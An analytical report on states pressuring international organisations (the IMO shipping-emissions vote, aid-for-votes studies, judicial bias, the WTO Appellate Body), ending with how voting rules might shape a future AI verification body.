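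The cost and scarcity of cleaner fuel are a serious alternative explanation. In September 2025 ordinary fuel oil cost about $484 a tonne in Singapore, while the equivalent amount of fully sustainable methanol cost nearly $1,900. Rystad Energy, a Norwegian consultancy, found "critical gaps" between the green fuel likely to be available and the amount the framework would require. These are good reasons for a government to oppose the timetable, but they do less to explain why so many governments changed their minds within six months, because cleaner fuel was already scarce and expensive in April.

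Commercial interests explain more of what happened inside the EU. Shipowners' groups in Greece, Cyprus and Malta said that neither shipping companies nor fuel producers were ready, and Greece and Cyprus then broke with the rest of the bloc by abstaining. Four days after the vote, Greece held up the EU's position for that year's UN climate summit because the text mentioned the IMO agreement. E&E News' *Trump’s anti-climate crusade crashes EU’s COP30 preparations* attributed the Greek reversal to pressure from industry and the United States. Newswav's *Brussels instructs EU countries to be tough on net-zero shipping goals* reported that Greece, Italy and Malta were still cautious about a revised compromise text at later talks in London. This suggests Greek doubts were more than a brief reaction to American threats.

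Saudi Arabia had opposed the fee for years and lobbied against it independently. A State Department official told the New York Times that the two countries had also worked together, and that this had helped governments with existing reservations to vote against the fee. Another American official told Bloomberg that some governments had assumed adoption was inevitable until the United States told them otherwise. American opposition may have given these governments political cover. If so, the campaign changed their votes but not their opinions, and they might have voted the same way if the United States had offered support without threats.

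A dispute over how the rules would take effect gave undecided governments another reason to wait. IMO amendments normally enter into force by tacit acceptance, or automatically unless one-third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, formally object. The United States and Saudi Arabia wanted explicit acceptance, under which the framework would take effect only after two-thirds of the parties, representing half the tonnage, had formally accepted it. A government can reasonably insist on explicit consent to a charge worth billions of dollars a year, but the change would also have exposed the framework's supporters to American threats for longer, because each would have had to send a formal acceptance after the vote. The drafting group left both options in the text, and the meeting adjourned before governments chose between them.

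The tonnage rule also gives some governments far more influence than their single vote suggests. Many ships are registered in Panama and Liberia, so a state that persuades those two governments comes much closer to blocking an amendment, even after a majority has adopted it. Panama voted for the framework in April and for delay in October. Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* that by May 2026 the State Department was naming Panama as a partner, together with Liberia, Saudi Arabia and Argentina.

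At the committee's next regular meeting, in spring 2026, delegates discussed the framework without having to adopt it. UCL counted 59 states that accepted it as the basis for further work, according to World Ports' *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*. Five of them had voted for delay in October, and ten had abstained or taken no position. Two other states moved in the opposite direction. This partial recovery in support is consistent with intimidation, since a government risks less by supporting a text in discussion than by voting to make it binding, but it is equally consistent with real doubts that the extra months had eased.

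The American threats probably swayed some of the smaller, more dependent states, and with a margin of eight votes, that could have decided the result. They are a less convincing explanation for Greece, which had its shipowners to consider, or for China. China had originally proposed a credit-trading scheme with no new levy on emissions, so it may never have strongly supported the part of the framework that raised money.

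### The argument about a global tax

The American government says it was resisting a tax that no American voter had approved. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "while I'm president, there will be no global taxes", according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework*. The framework would work much like a tax, and the Americans were entitled to call it one. Although it is formally a system of penalties for failing to meet a fuel standard, its designers meant it to raise the price of oil-based fuel, and it would bring the IMO's fund $10–15 billion a year.

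They also complained, fairly, that the draft left it to later guidelines to settle how the IMO would spend the revenue and who would decide, so members were voting on a large fund before knowing how it would work. The secretaries warned that shipping costs could rise by 10 per cent or more, although some analysts expected a smaller effect. A UN study commissioned by the IMO found that every option under discussion would increase shipping costs and do some damage to the world economy, but it did not count the benefits of limiting climate change.

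The White House claims that climate activists and the IMO were the real bullies, and accuses them of pressing governments to accept a bad policy. No comparable list of penalties from the framework's supporters is known. The United States could have argued against the framework, voted against it and refused to apply it. The best argument for going further is that refusal alone would not have spared American consumers the higher cost of goods arriving on foreign ships. That argument might justify compensating American importers, or even a port fee on ships that pass on the charge, but not barring Filipino sailors from going ashore or denying a Jamaican official a visa, because neither would make shipping cheaper.

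Eldar's defence of vote-trading applies more readily to a vote on rules like this one, but in a trade both sides expect to gain something, and the threatened states were offered only the chance to avoid punishment. The threats also cost the United States less than buying votes with aid would have, because the penalties depended on a decision that the members never took.

### The second postponement

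In February 2026 Marco Sylvester, a State Department official, warned that the IMO's future was at risk if it adopted decisions without explicit acceptance (The Maritime Executive, *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO*, 2026). On 16 March the United States formally asked the IMO to stop considering the framework (The National Law Review, 2026). Members kept the framework as the main negotiating text but agreed to consider alternatives.

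The adjourned session was due to resume on 4 December 2026. Five days of talks in late November failed to settle the remaining disputes, and the IMO extended its regular committee meeting into the day reserved for adoption, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). On 4 December, delegates put off the decision until 2027, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by WSOC-TV. According to Arab News, the new date for adoption is in October, and members would have to approve any alternative text in April. Saudi Arabia has proposed letting shipowners invest directly in projects that cut emissions instead of paying the charge. Rules adopted in 2027 could enter into force in 2029.

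The threats of 2025 only partly explain this second delay. War had since disrupted oil supplies, and governments were more worried about energy security. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said in Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal Is Delayed Again* that "the situation is not the same as it was 18 months ago." Some shipowners who had invested heavily in ships that run on liquefied natural gas also sided with the opponents.

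Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said his country would consider "taking the fight elsewhere", naming the International Court of Justice and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Judges there could rule on states' existing obligations to one another on climate change and marine pollution, but they could not adopt the framework on the members' behalf.

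## What statistical studies of votes and rulings show

Outsiders know about the threats over the shipping vote because American cabinet secretaries published them. In other cases someone leaked a message, an official talked too freely or the target complained. A bargain that both governments keep secret may never come to light. Many failed attempts also go unreported, because a government that turns down an offer then casts an ordinary vote that nobody has a reason to write about. If journalists have reported ten attempts and eight of them worked, the true success rate might be eight in ten or eight in two hundred. Famous cases therefore show that pressure happens, but not how common or effective it is.

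Economists and political scientists try to avoid relying only on cases that drew complaints by studying all the votes, loans or rulings over several decades. Someone who alleges vote-buying usually makes three claims at once: states pay for votes, the payments change how governments vote, and the changed votes alter the outcome. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third. American warnings probably changed India's vote on Iran in 2005, for example, but the resolution would have passed anyway.

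### What a seat on the Security Council is worth

Ten of the Security Council's 15 members serve two-year terms and cannot stand again immediately. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, used this rotation to test whether donors pay for votes with aid. A country's poverty and alliances change little on the day its term begins or ends, but the value of its vote changes at once. If donors pay for votes, aid should therefore rise when a country joins and fall when it leaves. It should also rise most in years of important decisions, which a country cannot predict when it starts campaigning for a seat. For example, when Angola and Cameroon started campaigning, they could not have known that they would be members in early 2003, when the United States wanted votes on Iraq.

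Kuziemko and Werker compared each developing country's aid in its Council years with the same country's aid in other years. They had data on American aid from 1946 to 2001 and on UN development aid from 1960 to 2001. Their basic model was:

ln(aid) = α + β × (on the Council) + controls + regional trend + year effect + country effect + error

The country effect removes anything permanent about a country, such as a long friendship with Washington, and the year effect removes changes in the overall aid budget. For American aid, β was 0.466, which means aid was 59 per cent higher than usual (e^0.466 ≈ 1.59) while a country held a Security Council seat. UN aid was 8 per cent higher. The measure of a year's importance was the number of New York Times articles that mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. In the most newsworthy years, American aid rose by about 170 per cent and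 UN aid by 53 per cent, while in the quietest years neither rose. American aid began rising in the year of a country's election and fell back close to its old level after the term ended.

This pattern is more convincing than the averages. The 59 per cent increase is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a lenient standard, and the 8 per cent increase could easily be due to chance. But the 170 per cent figure depends on how the calculation treats countries that received nothing. Zero has no logarithm, so Kuziemko and Werker entered it as $1, which makes a first grant of $1 million count as a millionfold increase. When they left out the years without aid, the increase for important years fell to about 40 per cent (a coefficient of 0.337). That was still statistically significant, but in the same calculation members serving in quiet years received about 41 per cent less than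 usual, which vote-buying does not readily explain.

Another, more innocent explanation is that a seat on the Council draws attention to a poor country's needs. Kuziemko and Werker answer that donors would not forget those needs as soon as the term ended. However, Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, points out that donors might be rewarding prominence. A member's prominence, like the aid, would be greatest in newsworthy years and fade when it left the Council, so the timing of the aid cannot rule this out.

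Most of the increase in UN aid came through the children's fund, UNICEF, which has always had an American head. Its aid to Council members rose by 63 per cent in important years, while four other UN agencies showed no significant change. Kuziemko and Werker infer that the United States used UNICEF to court Council members. They had good reason to expect an effect from UNICEF, but testing five agencies gives a fair chance of finding one apparent effect by luck.

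Research on the big international lenders has found a similar pattern. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) examined 197 countries between 1951 and 2004 and found that temporary members of the UN Security Council were more likely to have a programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency. It also found some evidence that members' loans came with fewer conditions. The relationship held after allowing for economic and political differences between countries. The Fund's five largest shareholders, led by the United States, controlled nearly 40 per cent of its votes at the time. Lending through the Fund lets them share the cost and hide the motive. Because the Fund pays out loans in instalments, they can also delay the next payment if a government votes against their wishes.

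Tanzania and Gabon each obtained a first IMF loan in the year they first joined the UN Security Council. An IMF spokesman attributed Tanzania's loan largely to the oil crisis, which is plausible for 1975. These examples are suggestive, but the systematic comparison deserves more weight because it also includes the many members that got no loan.

In *Development aid and international politics*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) studied 157 countries from 1970 to 2004. They found that UN Security Council members received more World Bank projects, but that membership had no effect on loan size.

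### Whether payments change votes

The Security Council studies are good evidence that powerful states favour governments whose votes they may need, but much weaker evidence that the favours changed any votes. Kuziemko and Werker acknowledge that nobody can observe how a government would have voted without the aid. Sponsors usually find out members' positions in advance and drop a resolution that would fail, so most recorded votes are unanimous.

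Governments disagree more openly in the UN General Assembly, but votes there are also hard to interpret. Countries that vote with the United States tend to receive more aid, which might mean that aid buys votes. As Carter and Stone (2010) note, it might also mean that donors prefer to help governments that already agree with them.

Dippel found a better test in the International Whaling Commission, where the prime minister of Antigua had described his country's bargain with Japan. The Commission votes openly, at one meeting a year, on a single subject. Japan always takes the pro-whaling side, and the United States, Britain and France oppose it. Dippel collected the votes from 1991 to 2006 and counted a country as pro-whaling in any year when it voted with Japan on more than 75 per cent of proposals. He then compared how the four donors changed their aid when a country moved to Japan's side.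 If aid changed only because the country had become poorer or better known, all four should have changed it in the same direction.

Japanese aid to a country was about $9 per person higher in the year after it joined the pro-whaling side, and about $18 higher from the second year on. Aid had not risen before the country joined. For a country of 80,000 people, $18 per person is about $1.4 million a year, a small sum for Japan.

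Dippel's data also show that Antigua did change its vote, which the prime minister's remark could not establish. Antigua agreed with Japan on 15 per cent of proposals in 1995, missed the 1996 meeting and agreed with Japan on every proposal in 1997. Japanese aid then increased. By the time the prime minister spoke in 2001, Antigua had been siding with Japan for four years.

This is the best statistical evidence that a donor rewards particular votes, but it does not quite prove that the reward caused them. Aid rose after the switch, so any inducement must have been a promise, which would not appear in aid figures. The countries that switched had often been losing American and British aid for three or four years, which would have made a Japanese offer more attractive, but Dippel cannot tell whether Japan approached them. He also cannot be sure that the Western donors were punishing these countries,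 because their later cuts may have continued the existing decline. The Japanese result depends heavily on a few Caribbean islands and is no longer statistically significant in one version that uses logarithms.

Japan proposed a secret ballot at every meeting from 2001 to 2006. This seems at odds with vote-buying, because secrecy would have made it harder to check that a government had voted as agreed. Dippel suggests that secrecy might still have suited Japan, because its supporters could have hidden an unpopular vote from their own citizens.

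Dippel also tried to reproduce two earlier studies that linked Japanese aid to whaling votes. He could not reproduce either result when he compared each country only with itself or used standard methods for calculating the margin of error. He used stronger methods to reach his own conclusion, but these failures are a reason to be cautious about older work on aid and votes.

Foreign aid may also influence which states get to vote on the Security Council. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) reports that states giving more foreign aid are more likely to win a Council seat. The General Assembly elects members by secret ballot, so a donor cannot check which states voted for it. Generous donors also tend to be rich and diplomatically active, which could win them votes even if no state traded its vote for aid.

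### Whether changed votes change outcomes

The new votes achieved little in the Whaling Commission. Ending the ban on commercial whaling required three-quarters of the votes cast, and Dippel notes that Japan's side never came close even to two-thirds in the period he studied. In 2006 it reached a simple majority and passed a declaration that criticised the debate as unscientific. Japan may have got the votes it paid for from individual governments, but it failed to end the ban, which was the rule it most wanted to change.

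The Shapley–Shubik index measures each member's voting power in a body such as the Security Council, where some members have a veto. If members joined the supporters of a proposal one at a time, a member's score would be the share of all possible orders in which that member turns a losing side into a winning one. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation that gives each permanent member of the Council 19.6 per cent of the voting power and each temporary member less than 0.2 per cent.

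Dreher and colleagues suggest that a powerful state might still pay for extra votes as insurance in case a supporter defects, and because a large majority makes a military campaign look more legitimate. They cite research which found that the Council's backing can raise an American president's approval rating by up to nine points. Jack Straw similarly thought that the size of the vote against Iran mattered as well as the result.

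The index assumes that voters are equally likely to join a coalition in any order, so it is a poor guide to a close vote. Governments closed the Yemen inquiry by three votes and postponed the shipping charge by eight. In a body with no vetoes and two evenly matched sides, a few bought votes could decide the result. The aid studies measure what governments received, so they cannot show how often bought votes do so.

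### Judges and the governments that choose them

Bias among judges is easier to measure than pressure on them. The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, has 15 elected judges, and a state with no judge of its nationality on the bench may appoint one for its case. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, tested whether characteristics of judges' home countries predicted their votes. They found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them and states about as wealthy as their own. They found weaker evidence that judges favour states with similar political systems and cultures, and little or no evidence that regional or military alignments matter.

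A judge who votes for her own country may fear for her career, but she may also share its view of the law, perhaps because her government chose her for that reason. The data cannot separate these motives. The weak result on military alliances counts against the idea that great powers direct whole blocs of judges. It does not exclude a threat that frightens every judge equally, because the method compares judges with one another. A judge's vote for her home state will also often leave the outcome unchanged, since both sides may have a judge of their own and the other judges outnumber them.

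A newer study gives geopolitics a larger role. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, used the court's non-unanimous votes up to January 2023 to place the judges on a scale according to who voted with whom. The judges divided along lines similar to those of their home countries in the General Assembly. Posner and de Figueiredo asked a different question, whether judges favour particular litigants, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Dyevre's analysis leaves out unanimous votes, in which judges from rival countries agreed. The similarity between judges and their home countries could come from how governments select judges, without any pressure on them once they are in office.

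The European Court of Human Rights provides better evidence about how career concerns affect rulings. Each member state has one judge on the court, which hears complaints against those states. In *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008), Erik Voeten analysed the judges' dissents and found no evidence of systematic cultural or geopolitical bias, but some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own governments.

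In 2010 the court's member states replaced renewable six-year terms with a single nine-year term, so judges no longer needed their governments' support for reappointment. Molbæk-Steensig, in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, finds that judges on non-renewable terms write more separate opinions that criticise the states that appointed them and fewer that defend them. Because the judges' incentives changed while the court's basic task did not, this suggests that the power to reappoint had been influencing some judges, even if no government ever made a threat. But judges write separate opinions alongside a judgment, so this change does not show that more states lost their cases. Other changes at the court after 2010 may also have contributed.

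### Rulings at the World Trade Organization

Three-member panels, appointed for each case, hear trade disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO). A panel can soften a ruling through judicial economy, deciding a case without ruling on all the arguments. In *The Politics of Judicial Economy at the World Trade Organization*, Busch and Pelc (2010) found that panels did this in 41 per cent of rulings. They argue that panels do it when the wider membership is unsure about the consequences of a broad ruling. They gauge this uncertainty from the submissions of governments that are not parties to the case, particularly those that do not clearly favour one side.

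Governments are entitled to make such submissions, and a panel that reads them and rules narrowly may simply be prudent. Ryan Brutger and Julia Morse, however, concluded that panellists have incentives to moderate rulings against the most powerful members, including concern that a powerful loser might not comply, according to their abstract as reprinted in *Do WTO Panels Use Judicial Economy to Favor the U.S. and EU* (2015), a trade-law blog post. The blogger had not expected the result but accepted that there were data for it.

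Rulings can favour powerful states without anyone threatening a panel. If panellists expect the United States or the EU to ignore a sweeping defeat, they may write a narrower ruling on their own initiative. There would then be no threat to leak and no official to question. The pattern has other possible explanations, since cases against the United States or the EU may differ from other cases in ways that are hard to control for.

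Guzman and Simmons examined which governments complain about which others at the WTO and found no evidence that poor countries avoid complaints against powerful ones for fear of retaliation. The data better fitted the explanation that poor countries lack the money, lawyers and institutions to bring many cases, and so choose wealthy opponents, where a win is worth more.

### How the Appellate Body stopped working

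Until 2019, a government that lost before a WTO panel could appeal to the organization's Appellate Body. Its seven members served four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them heard each appeal. The WTO fills these posts by consensus, so any member government can block an appointment. In May 2016 the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean law professor, saying that rulings he had helped to decide went beyond what was needed to settle the disputes. Thirteen former members protested that linking reappointment to particular rulings endangered the body's independence.

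The United States publicly tied a personal penalty to specific decisions, as it did with its sanctions on the International Criminal Court's judges. American officials replied that reappointment was never automatic and that members had a duty to consider a candidate's record. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. After the terms of two of the last three members ended on 10 December 2019, the body could no longer hear new appeals.

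The American complaints were real and long-standing. Governments of both parties had objected that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, let members finish cases after their terms had ended, and created obligations that countries had never accepted, especially on duties against unfairly cheap imports. In late 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a decision that addressed many of these points. The United States rejected it, saying that restating the rules would not help until members understood why the body had ignored them. It was reasonable to ask why, but the blockade continued during the discussions and protected the United States from adverse rulings.

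A government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to a body with no members. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing to the EU over nickel exports. The United States did the same in January 2023, after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs.

In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others created a substitute by agreeing to settle appeals between themselves by arbitration. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025. The arbitrators issued their first award in December 2022, in a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen fries. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement does not cover its cases. WTO ministers promised in 2022 to have a fully working dispute system by 2024 but missed the deadline. About 130 members have repeatedly proposed starting to fill the vacant seats, but the United States blocked the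 proposal every time through the end of 2025.

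## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The United States stopped the WTO's Appellate Body by refusing to consent to appointments, which it could do without any other government's support. States that lack such a veto need officials or other governments to act for them. The table compares the attempts. Evidence counts as strong when the pressing state's own officials openly linked the pressure to the body's findings, or when that state's documents have been corroborated. It is moderate when it comes from the target, a former official or uncorroborated documents, and weak when it rests on unnamed sources or timing.

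| Pressing state | Target | Lever | Stage | Evidence | Outcome | Later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2002 | OPCW head José Bustani | Dues; motion to dismiss him | Head of secretariat | Strong for the campaign, moderate for the dues | Dismissed | Tribunal set the dismissal aside; he did not return |
| United States, 2003 | Undecided Security Council members | Spying on their votes and dependencies; alleged inducements | Decision | Strong for the spying, weak for offers | No vote; inspectors' reports unchanged | None |
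| United States, 2004–05 | IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei | Opposition to a third term; threats to voters | Head of secretariat | Strong for the opposition, moderate for threats | Reappointed | United States dropped its objection |
| United States, 2005–06 | India, on the IAEA Board | Nuclear deal before Congress | Decision | Strong | India voted against Iran | None |
| Saudi Arabia and allies, 2016 | UN Secretary-General | Money for UN programmes | Publication | Moderate | Coalition taken off the list | Relisted, then removed again in 2020 |
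| United States, from 2016 | WTO Appellate Body | Blocked appointments | Decision by judges | Strong | No new appeals heard since 2019 | None |
| Saudi Arabia, 2017–21 | Human Rights Council members | Trade; allegedly aid and access to Mecca | Mandate to investigate | Moderate for 2017, weak for 2021 | Yemen inquiry closed | None |
| Western governments (alleged), 2018–19 | OPCW report on Douma | None identified | Assessment | Weak | Toxicologists' opinion left out | None |
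| China, 2018–22 | UN human rights office; Human Rights Council | Access and cooperation | Publication, then debate | Strong for the request to withhold, weak for threats | Report late; debate refused | Report published in August 2022 |
| United States, 2019–26 | ICC judges and prosecutors | Visa bans and sanctions | Decision by judges | Strong | No ruling visibly changed | Lifted in 2021, new ones from 2025 |
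| Russia, 2023 | FATF members | Energy, arms and trade | Decision | Moderate | Russia not listed | None |
| Iran, 2025–26 | IAEA and its Board | Inspectors' access; threats to retaliate | Evidence and decision | Strong | Resolutions passed; IAEA lost track of the uranium | None by December 2026 |
| United States, 2025 | IMO members | Tariffs, port fees, visas, sanctions | Rule-making, before any finding | Strong | Vote postponed | None; postponed again |

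The United States accounts for seven of the 13 rows. American officials often announce their threats, talk about them afterwards or leak them, so the table cannot show which governments apply pressure most often.

### Where the pressure worked

States mostly tried to influence how delegates voted, who held posts and what was published. Only Iran clearly bargained with the evidence itself, by withholding access. No case contains proof that an inspector altered a measurement or technical conclusion because of a threat or reward. This may be partly because colleagues and rival governments can check a laboratory result, whereas a delegate can change a vote without explaining it. But an official who softens a draft may leave no trace outside the organization, so the table probably understates pressure on secretariats.

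Inspectors and judges who had to give reasons resisted pressure better than delegates did. Blix and ElBaradei did not change their reports on Iraq, and the ICC's judges ruled against Israel after the United States had sanctioned several of their colleagues. The main exception is Ban Ki-moon, who had sole authority over the UN list and gave way, though the threatened cuts would have hurt children rather than him.

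Support from the pressing state's allies mattered at least as much as the target's character. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session of the Conference* (2002) records a roll-call vote in which 14 of the European Union's 15 members at the time voted to dismiss Bustani and France abstained. The United States lacked such backing against ElBaradei three years later.

Courts could do little to reverse what states had gained. A tribunal can declare a dismissal unlawful and award money, but no court could reopen the Yemen inquiry, because the Human Rights Council was free to let it lapse. The prospect of compensation did not make removing Bustani expensive either. Before the vote, three ambassadors put the cost of ending his contract at 217,335 euros, of which the American share, at 22 per cent, would have been about 48,000 euros. When a state's gain was reversed, an official or a new government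 was usually responsible. António Guterres relisted the Saudi-led coalition, and President Biden lifted the first sanctions on ICC officials.

### The price of blocking a vote

A simple model helps to explain why some votes are easier to change than others. Suppose a government gains *v* from supporting a finding, counting everything it cares about, including its view of the facts, its alliances and opinion at home. Another state threatens a penalty *p* if the government supports the finding, or offers a reward *p* if it does not. The government supports the finding only if *v* is greater than *p*. If *k* governments have to change their votes and each has the same price, then:

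cost of blocking = *k* × *p*

Some votes are easier to sway than others, so a state applying pressure would start with those. Outsiders rarely learn what it takes to sway a vote, but they can use the tally and the voting rule to work out how many votes the state would need to change the outcome.

The motion against Bustani needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, and passed by 48 votes to 7. It would have failed if 12 of the states that voted yes had voted no instead, if 35 of them had abstained, or if 18 of the abstaining states had voted no. Seventeen abstaining states would not have been enough, because 48 votes out of 72 is exactly two-thirds.

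Nine Latin American and 13 African countries abstained. Those two groups could have saved him by voting no, without any other state changing its vote. Members' unpaid dues mattered less. Thirteen states attended but do not appear in the roll-call, presumably because they had lost their voting rights for not paying. If all 13 had been able to vote and had opposed the motion, it would still have passed with eight votes more than it needed. The allegation that the United States paid other members' arrears is unproven. If it is true, the payments would have decided the result only if they had produced at least 35 of the 48 yes votes.

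The next table applies the same calculation to other votes. "Changes of side" means the smallest number of governments on the winning side that would have had to vote the other way to reverse the result. The last column gives the number of abstaining governments that could have reversed the result instead.

| Vote | For–against–abstaining | Majority of votes cast | Changes of side | Abstaining states |
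|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss Bustani, 2002 | 48–7–43 | Two-thirds | 12 | 18 |
| Find Iran non-compliant, September 2005 | 22–1–12 | Simple | 11 | All 12 not enough |
| Renew the Yemen inquiry, 2021 | 18–21–7 | Simple | 2 | 4 |
| Debate the Xinjiang report, 2022 | 17–19–11 | Simple | 2 | 3 |
| Adjourn the shipping vote, 2025 | 57–49–21 | Simple | 4 | 8 |

Some of these calculations depend on how a body treats ties. The Human Rights Council follows the rules of the General Assembly's committees, which treat a tied proposal as rejected. One change of side would have produced an 18–18 tie over Xinjiang, so the sponsors needed two. At the IMO, the opponents of delay needed only a tie. The motion to adjourn required 54 of the 106 votes cast, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*, and four changes of side would have left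 it with 53. Some bodies vote again before a tie becomes final. Under the 2013 edition of the OPCW's rules of procedure, members have time to reconsider, and the proposal is rejected only if the second vote is also tied. The delay would also give a state applying pressure more time to find one more vote.

These numbers show how little pressure could have been enough, but not how much anyone applied. Dippel's whaling study implies $1.4 million a year in extra Japanese aid for a small Caribbean island. At that rate, two votes would cost less than $3 million a year, though Indonesia would presumably want far more than Antigua did.

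### What the model leaves out

According to the model, no state had reason to offer anything for India's vote in September 2005, because the resolution against Iran would have passed without it. The sponsors wanted it anyway, to make the majority larger and broader. A vote can therefore be worth bargaining for even when the result is safe, and some countries' votes are more valuable than others.

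A large majority can also have legal value. The Maritime Executive reported that supporters of the shipping framework came to fear they would not win "with sufficient authority" to discourage written objections that could still overturn the decision.

A lopsided vote may also be cheap to buy. A government's *v* has two parts, which can be written as:

*v* = *e* + *q* × *b*

Here *e* is what the government gains from being seen to vote as it does, *b* is what it gains if its side wins, and *q* is the probability that its own vote decides the result. When the result is certain, *q* is close to zero, and the government loses only *e* by changing its vote. India could see that opposing the resolution would not save Iran. A government's vote is most useful to the pressing state when the result is close, but *q* is then higher, so a government that cares about the result should ask for more to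 change its vote.

In the model, each government's *v* is independent of the others, but in practice governments watch one another. On 24 April 2002 the British government explained its vote against Bustani in a written answer in Hansard (2002), saying he had clearly lost the confidence of "a significant number" of Executive Council members. The United States had lost the Council vote in March, but Britain treated that vote as evidence that Bustani could no longer lead, so the United States could still use it to persuade others. The first votes that a pressing state obtains may therefore make later ones easier to obtain.

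A state that buys 12 votes must provide 12 rewards, but one that threatens 12 governments need do nothing more if they all give in. If any defy it, it must punish them or lose credibility. A state can also make one public threat to everyone, as American cabinet secretaries did before the shipping vote, and then the burden on it hardly depends on *k*. The model is therefore a better guide to bargains like the one Antigua's prime minister described than to the American campaign at the IMO.

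### How voting rules change the price

Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an abstention works like a no vote in the Executive Council but not in the Conference. The March motion against Bustani failed in the Council with 17 votes for and 5 against, but those 17 were 77 per cent of the votes cast, which would have been enough under the Conference's rule.

People were confused at the time about the majority needed for dismissal. Disarmament Diplomacy records that on 9 April Bustani's assistant said it would take two-thirds of the whole membership, while other reports gave a lower threshold. Some governments may have decided to abstain because they thought it would protect him, although they should have known the rule by the day of the vote.

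Abstaining is usually easier for a government than voting no, because it can tell both sides that it did not oppose them. A rule that counts abstentions as opposition therefore makes decisions easier to block. FDD (2021), a hawkish American research institute, identified 38 OPCW members that often abstained and argued that their abstentions made the Council's threshold harder to reach. Any 14 of the Council's 41 members can block a decision on substance by abstaining or being absent.

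The Conference counts only the votes cast, which can help an inspectorate as well as hurt the person who leads it. In 2021 members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to sanction Syria over chemical weapons, according to The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria*. The votes in favour were 85 per cent of those cast. If the proposal had needed two-thirds of all 193 members, it would have fallen 42 votes short of the required 129.

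Supermajority rules likewise protect whoever benefits from inaction. They make it harder to dismiss a director-general, but also harder to condemn an accused state. Consensus is the extreme case, because one government can block a decision without paying any other. In 2026 Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers told the IMO that any shipping framework should be based on consensus, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). If the IMO accepted that, none of them would need to recruit supporters for another postponement.

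A rule can also require the side that wants to stop an investigation to win the vote. The OPCW's Council can halt a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes if all 41 members count. The inspected state would have to win over most of the Council, whereas 14 abstentions are enough to stop a finding against it. When the Human Rights Council gives an investigation a time-limited mandate, its supporters have to win a vote to extend it.

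Procedural motions give a state another way to hold up a decision, under a different voting threshold. Herbert Engineering's *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief* gives a two-thirds threshold for adopting the shipping framework, so 36 governments could have blocked it if the same 106 had been eligible and had voted. Adjourning required 54 votes, but each was probably much easier to obtain. The OPCW's rules allow the same tactic, since a simple majority can adjourn debate on any item before members vote on the substance.

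Secret ballots make votes harder to verify. A state that cannot see how a government voted can still reward or punish it for the overall result, but the government can take the money and vote as it likes. At the OPCW, any delegate can demand a roll-call, so a single state can make every member's vote public. Ten members can ask for a secret ballot, but only in elections. The members dismissed Bustani by roll-call, so the American delegation heard how each of them voted.

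A secret ballot protects governments from pressure only if their votes stay secret, and the IAEA Board's confidential ballot on Iran in September 2005 leaked. A government under pressure can also prove how it voted by showing someone its ballot paper. With proxy voting, the state applying the pressure would not need proof, because it could cast the bought vote itself. The IMO's governing council has agreed to allow remote voting but not proxy voting.

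The main objection to secret ballots is that citizens could no longer hold their governments responsible for their votes. Togo's voters can find out that their government voted to close the Yemen inquiry after abstaining a year earlier, and can ask why. In a secret ballot, the government could have taken Saudi money and denied changing its vote. Secrecy also deprives researchers of the evidence they use to detect pressure, as with the FATF's private decisions on Russia.

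Secret voting is easier to defend when members choose or dismiss an official than when they decide whether a state broke a treaty. Delegates may be more candid about a candidate for director-general if the winner and the winner's sponsors cannot find out who opposed the appointment. Other governments need public reasons before they can rely on a finding about compliance, and members cannot give convincing reasons for votes they refuse to disclose.

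## Who would control the findings of an AI verification body

Governments rarely rewrite an organisation's voting rules after joining it. No AI verification body exists, so the founders of one could still choose rules that make its findings hard to influence. So far, the United States and China have agreed only to talk about AI and warn each other of serious incidents.

### What exists at the end of 2026

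China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 during a round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, and the two sides agreed to hold another round by November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose, Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

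On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before their release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) gave the 27th as the date of the next round, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

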